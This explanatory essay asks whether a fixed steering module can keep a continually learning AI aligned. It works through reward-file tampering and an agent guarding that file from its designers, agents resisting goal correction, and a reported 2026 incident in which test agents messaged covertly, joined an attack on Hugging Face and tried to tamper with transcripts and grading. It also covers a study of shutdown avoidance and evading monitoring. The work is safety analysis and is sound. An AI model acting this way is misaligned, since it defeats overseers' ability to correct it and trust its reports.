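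*FormalJudge* also tests formal verification, in which software checks whether precisely stated conditions hold. The method's lead over the best ordinary judge grew with the size of the agent. It relies less on the judge's ability to recognize a convincing but false account, but someone still has to state the right conditions, and nobody knows how to do that for something like human welfare.

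## Does the steering last as the learner keeps learning?

The experiments on capability gaps compare a supervisor with a learner at one point in time, or over a single training run. A company that uses an agent for years also needs to know whether the steering still works as the agent learns. Suppose the designers of the bank-balance agent have fixed its reward and it now values honest profit. In its second year, it reads about offshore accounts, gets access to a new payment system and works out which deals the auditors tend to sample, but its steering module has not changed since the first day.

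### Continual learning

Developers usually adjust a language model's weights during training and then keep them fixed while people use it, whereas brains learn continually. Byrnes gives the example of a learner that believes demand falls when prices rise, and then reads that many studies find no job losses from minimum wages. A brain-like learner would work out a subtler view that fits both its belief and the findings, and would build on that view afterwards, whether it encountered the conflict during training or during use.

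Byrnes thinks brain-like AI would have to keep learning, and that this is bad for safety. He compares the AI to a newly sworn-in president who wants to serve the people and never become corrupt. The president can give an honest accountant all the bank passwords and ask her to report anything suspicious, or meet regularly with a sensible friend. Such measures help a little, but none determines what the president will want later. Similarly, an AI that is trying in good faith to be helpful today will keep reading and having new ideas, and Byrnes doesn't see how anyone could be sure it will still be trying to help six months from now.

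He also expects developers to train such an AI once, at great cost, and then run many copies, each of which would keep learning in its own job. If each copy independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going badly wrong in a year, a company running 1,000 copies would have a 63% chance of at least one such failure in the first year.

Developers could try switching off learning before they release the AI. Byrnes compares the result to a person who can't form new memories and forgets your name within a minute. A reader replied that people who take the sedative Rohypnol form no lasting memories but can still recall a name from a couple of minutes ago, so some remembering may not involve permanent learning. Byrnes was mildly surprised but didn't change his mind. The dispute matters less for safety than for neuroscience, because he expects any substitute for continual learning to bring much the same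 danger. One such substitute might be an agent with fixed weights that reads its own growing file of notes.

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that lifelong learning could erase an agent's "factory settings" for good behaviour "by dilution or by deliberate choice". He concludes that we should aim only for agents whose behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is roughly what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals. We can accept that standard in people partly because one person's lapse usually does limited harm, but it is riskier for an agent that runs a thousand copies of itself or controls a power grid.

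A steering module that stays active can undo some of the drift. Your midbrain keeps detecting spiders all your life, so if a predictor has drifted, the next real spider will trigger a correction. Hunger also returns every day, regardless of what you have learned. Drift is more likely to build up where the module sends no correction. For example, if the bank-balance agent gradually comes to count flattery as honest service, a script that checks balances, debts and logins won't correct it.

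The steering component may not need to understand the learner's new ideas, though. Byrnes had argued that people would struggle to do the steering because they would have to grade thoughts made of concepts the AI had invented. He compared this to judging how the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is doing from a printout of the connections in his brain. A reader objected that Carlsen's own steering component doesn't understand chess either. People could instead train predictors of things they do understand, such as the future climate, and let the learner connect its own concepts to them. Byrnes agreed and revised the passage.

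That answers the worry about new concepts well, since the predictors can keep learning as the concepts change. But the reader admitted that a complete list of what people need and want might be too hard to write. Predictors also need corrections from real events, and we don't want to learn that one was wrong only after the climate is ruined.

### Giving an earlier version a veto

Developers could save a copy of the AI while it still behaves well, then run the copy from time to time and let it block some of the later version's decisions. Byrnes thinks this is a reasonable idea, maybe even a good one, but he objects that the later version might work out how to trick or manipulate the copy. He also points out that the later version might have changed for the better, in which case the copy would hold it back.

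The snapshot is in effect a supervisor that stays the same while the learner becomes less and less like it. Replacing it every month would keep the capability gap small, but small changes in the agent's values could then add up. Suppose the importance the agent places on honesty is measured on a 100-point scale and starts at 100, and no snapshot can detect a drop of less than 2 points. A snapshot from the first day will flag the change once the agent falls to 98, provided the agent hasn't fooled it. With monthly replacements, the agent could lose almost 2 points a month and be at about 76 after a year without any snapshot flagging a change.

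Keeping an old snapshot as well as a recent one would help. But when the two disagree, someone has to decide whether the agent has become worse or has learned something since developers saved the old snapshot. This is Byrnes's second objection again. And no snapshot can reveal a fault that the agent already had when developers saved that snapshot.

### Acting on the reward signal

A learner that knows how its rewards reach it has an option that it didn't have before, which is to produce them itself. Suppose the bank-balance agent earns a reward of 100 a week for honest work. It discovers the file where the module stores the reward, and calculates that after one unrewarded week spent breaking in, it could write 1,000 there every week. With a discount factor of 0.9 per week, the returns are

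- honest work: 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000
- tampering: 0.9 × 1,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 9,000

Even if the designers would switch the agent off after a failed break-in, ending its rewards, tampering would have the higher expected reward whenever its chance of success was above one in nine. An agent that succeeded would have a reason to keep the designers away from the file, since repairing it would end the large rewards.

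This calculation assumes an agent that wants reward for its own sake. According to the counter-argument, an agent judges each plan by the goals it already has. Suppose it values honest deals at 10 each and expects to make 50 of them next year. It predicts that once it can write its own rewards, it will stop making deals, so the tampering plan scores 0, while carrying on as before scores 500. The agent knows that the reward in the file would be enormous, but its current goals give that reward no value.

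Many people who have never taken heroin believe it would feel wonderful but avoid it because of what it would do to their work and families. This protection is weak because once a drug has directly activated the brain's reward system, the person learns to want it, as happens in addiction. An agent would therefore have to avoid accessing the reward file by accident as well as on purpose.

The counter-argument is one of several claims that certain behaviours help an agent achieve almost any goal. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, summarises the best-known version, by Stephen Omohundro (2008). Omohundro expected sufficiently capable goal-directed systems to develop drives such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, because these help with most objectives. Keeping its present goals also helps a system achieve them, since a future self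 with different goals won't pursue the present ones. Hinton uses similar reasoning when he expects a caring AI to want to keep its maternal instinct.

None of this reasoning depends on the goals being good. An agent would preserve whatever goals it had when it became capable enough to protect them:

| What the agent values by then | How it treats the steering module |
|---|---|
| Honest profit | Leaves the reward signal alone, but may resist changes to its goals |
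| Passing audits | Leaves the signal alone, but may block a repair that would teach it to value honesty |
| The reward signal | Takes over the signal and guards it |

An agent's goals can therefore last even when the steering does not. In every row, the agent has some reason to stop the module from changing it. Designers may welcome this if they gave the agent the right goals early on. If they didn't, they would lose their chance to try again, and the agent's behaviour might look the same in both cases. One way to keep that chance is to give the agent a goal that includes accepting correction, such as Herd's "do what I mean, and check with me", because an agent that protected this goal would also protect the designers' ability to correct it.

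Byrnes's example of the president is also a reason not to rely on an AI to preserve its own goals, since the president wants to stay honest but can't guarantee it. An AI might do better, because it could save copies of itself and compare their answers from month to month. But this would take skill, and until the AI had that skill, it could lose its good intentions without noticing.

### Contraception, sweeteners and parental care

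Natural selection favoured people who had surviving children, and it gave them a drive that rewards sex. For most of human history, sex led to children often enough. Then people learned how conception happens and found reliable ways to prevent it. The drive is as strong as ever, but satisfying it no longer has to lead to children. People who doubt that a small module can control a stronger learner see this as a clear case of a learner escaping. Artificial sweeteners, which give the sweet taste without the calories, are a simpler case.

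Defenders of small modules reply that the drives have held up well. The brain's circuits reward sex and sweetness, not descendants or calories as such, and people still want sex and sweetness after decades of learning and in cultures very different from their ancestors'. Parental care is a stronger example for their side. Parents often look after their children for twenty years and worry about them for decades afterward. Learning that evolution produced this concern doesn't make it go away. As the goal-preservation argument predicts, few parents would take a pill that removed it, even though their lives would be easier.

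The two sides disagree about what corresponds to the AI's designers. Contraception is a failure if natural selection fills that role, because the outcome selection favoured stopped happening, but not if the designers want only what the circuit rewards. Both readings can apply to the same household, since couples often use contraception to do more for the children they already have.

The pessimists' reading seems to fit ordinary engineering better. A capable learner can raise an account balance without earning an honest profit, much as people use contraception to have sex without having children. Parental care is more relevant to the hope that designers could reward something so close to what they want that it wouldn't matter if the learner pursued nothing else.

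#### Genes and the brains they build

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggests that genes relate to the brains they build as people will relate to superintelligent AI. DNA is slow, stupid and unaware of its surroundings compared with a nervous system, yet animals have mostly behaved in ways that spread their genes for about 540 million years.

He illustrates how this could happen with a simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991. Simulated creatures lived among food, obstacles and carnivores. Each had one network that chose its actions and learned during its life, and another that judged how well things were going and stayed fixed from birth. In the first generations the fixed networks gave terrible judgements, so the creatures learned to run at carnivores and avoid food, and they died out. After many generations, the surviving fixed networks gave good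 judgements, and learning then made the creatures competent very quickly.

This is a small fixed module that successfully steers a learner. But it evolved over quadrillions of attempts, in which the animals with bad modules died out, and we won't have that many attempts at AI. Miller stresses that the animals alive today are the survivors of this process, and that nearly all vertebrate species go extinct within a million years.

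Byrnes, replying to Miller, doesn't think we can learn much from the death toll, because evolution solves every problem, even those an engineer would find easy, by huge amounts of trial and error. He accepts that there may be no shortcut to a good reward function, though he spends most of his working days looking for one.

Miller also describes how animals evolve ways to exploit each other's drives, which is another difficulty for anyone who wants a module to last. A chick can beg harder than its siblings to get more than its share of food, and males of some species court females with fake gifts that contain no nourishment. In response, parents evolve some resistance to begging and females some suspicion of gifts. Parental care has therefore lasted partly because evolution kept retuning it, and a reused reward function doesn't get that retuning.

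The learners in these examples were also limited in ways that a future AI might not be. A person learns for only about eighty years and can alter the hypothalamus only crudely. The cases show that drives can persist through a lot of learning, but they are weaker evidence about a learner that can read its own reward code.

### AI systems in 2026

Language models mostly keep fixed weights while they work, so they offer little direct evidence about drift. They do show what capable agents may do when they start investigating whatever scores them. In July 2026, OpenAI ran many agents through ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for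 sharing AI models.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two people to OpenAI to investigate the attack, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers. The agents hardly needed the answers, because within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they got a flag, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts, swap the target program for an easier one, or tamper with the grading. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI hadn't built that check, and a flag obtained by cheating would have passed.

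The incident fits the argument that a learner which knows about its scorer will act on that knowledge, even if some of what it believes is false. It doesn't show that the agents valued a high score for its own sake. A reader's comment on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator's personal account, suggests that they were trying very hard to finish the task and that influencing the evaluator was a useful way to do it. Some agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the others, which is odd behaviour for an agent that cares only about its own score. There is also no sign that the agents' goals changed over those few days, although their knowledge of the test and their ability to act together grew.

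In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Their judgement is poor evidence that the steering works, because they based it mainly on the limited capabilities of Anthropic's models and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. The review was also fairly light and relied entirely on the company's own report.

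A model that is safe because its abilities are limited becomes less safe as they grow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, automated AI research. It again rated the risk from the July models as low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

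Good behaviour in current models doesn't necessarily show that the steering will last, either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) called most of today's language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones.

#### Does steerability fall as capability rises?

Hoscilowicz tested his "control collapse" hypothesis, which holds that interventions that used to suppress a bad behaviour stop working, or become unreliable, as models grow more capable. He gave Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters 76 written scenarios that tempt a model into behaviours such as avoiding shutdown, evading monitoring or copying itself. He added a short instruction to each scenario. One version told the model to put finishing its objective first and preserve its ability to act, and the other told it to be transparent and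 accept being overruled. Another AI then judged whether each response proposed or endorsed the bad behaviour.

| Model | Bad responses, told to keep its ability to act | Bad responses, told to accept being overruled |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, no instruction training | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 30B, no instruction training | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 4B, trained to follow instructions | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 30B, trained to follow instructions | 81.7% | 2.8% |
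| 4B, trained for long reasoning | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B, trained for long reasoning | 73.2% | 4.2% |

A sentence or two changed the models' answers enormously, and the larger models were no harder to restrain. Training made a much bigger difference than size did. Among the trained models, the larger ones look slightly easier to restrain, but Hoscilowicz advises against reading anything into differences of a few points, and the percentages for the instruction-trained pair match 3 and 2 bad responses out of 71.

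So there was no collapse between 4 and 30 billion parameters. Both sizes are far below those of the most capable models of 2026, and a collapse could still occur at larger sizes, perhaps abruptly, as happened with some of the larger networks in Pan and colleagues' simulations. The test also covers only a single reply, written right after someone has told the model how to behave. It doesn't follow a model through months of work or give it a chance to learn about or interfere with its supervisor.

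High steerability may itself make steering less durable. One instruction kept the 30B model's bad responses to 2.8%, and the opposite instruction raised them to 81.7%. Hoscilowicz worries mainly about attackers, who can retrain a model, not just instruct it, once its weights are public. But an agent that works for months also reads emails, web pages and its own old notes, any of which might contain the opposite instruction.
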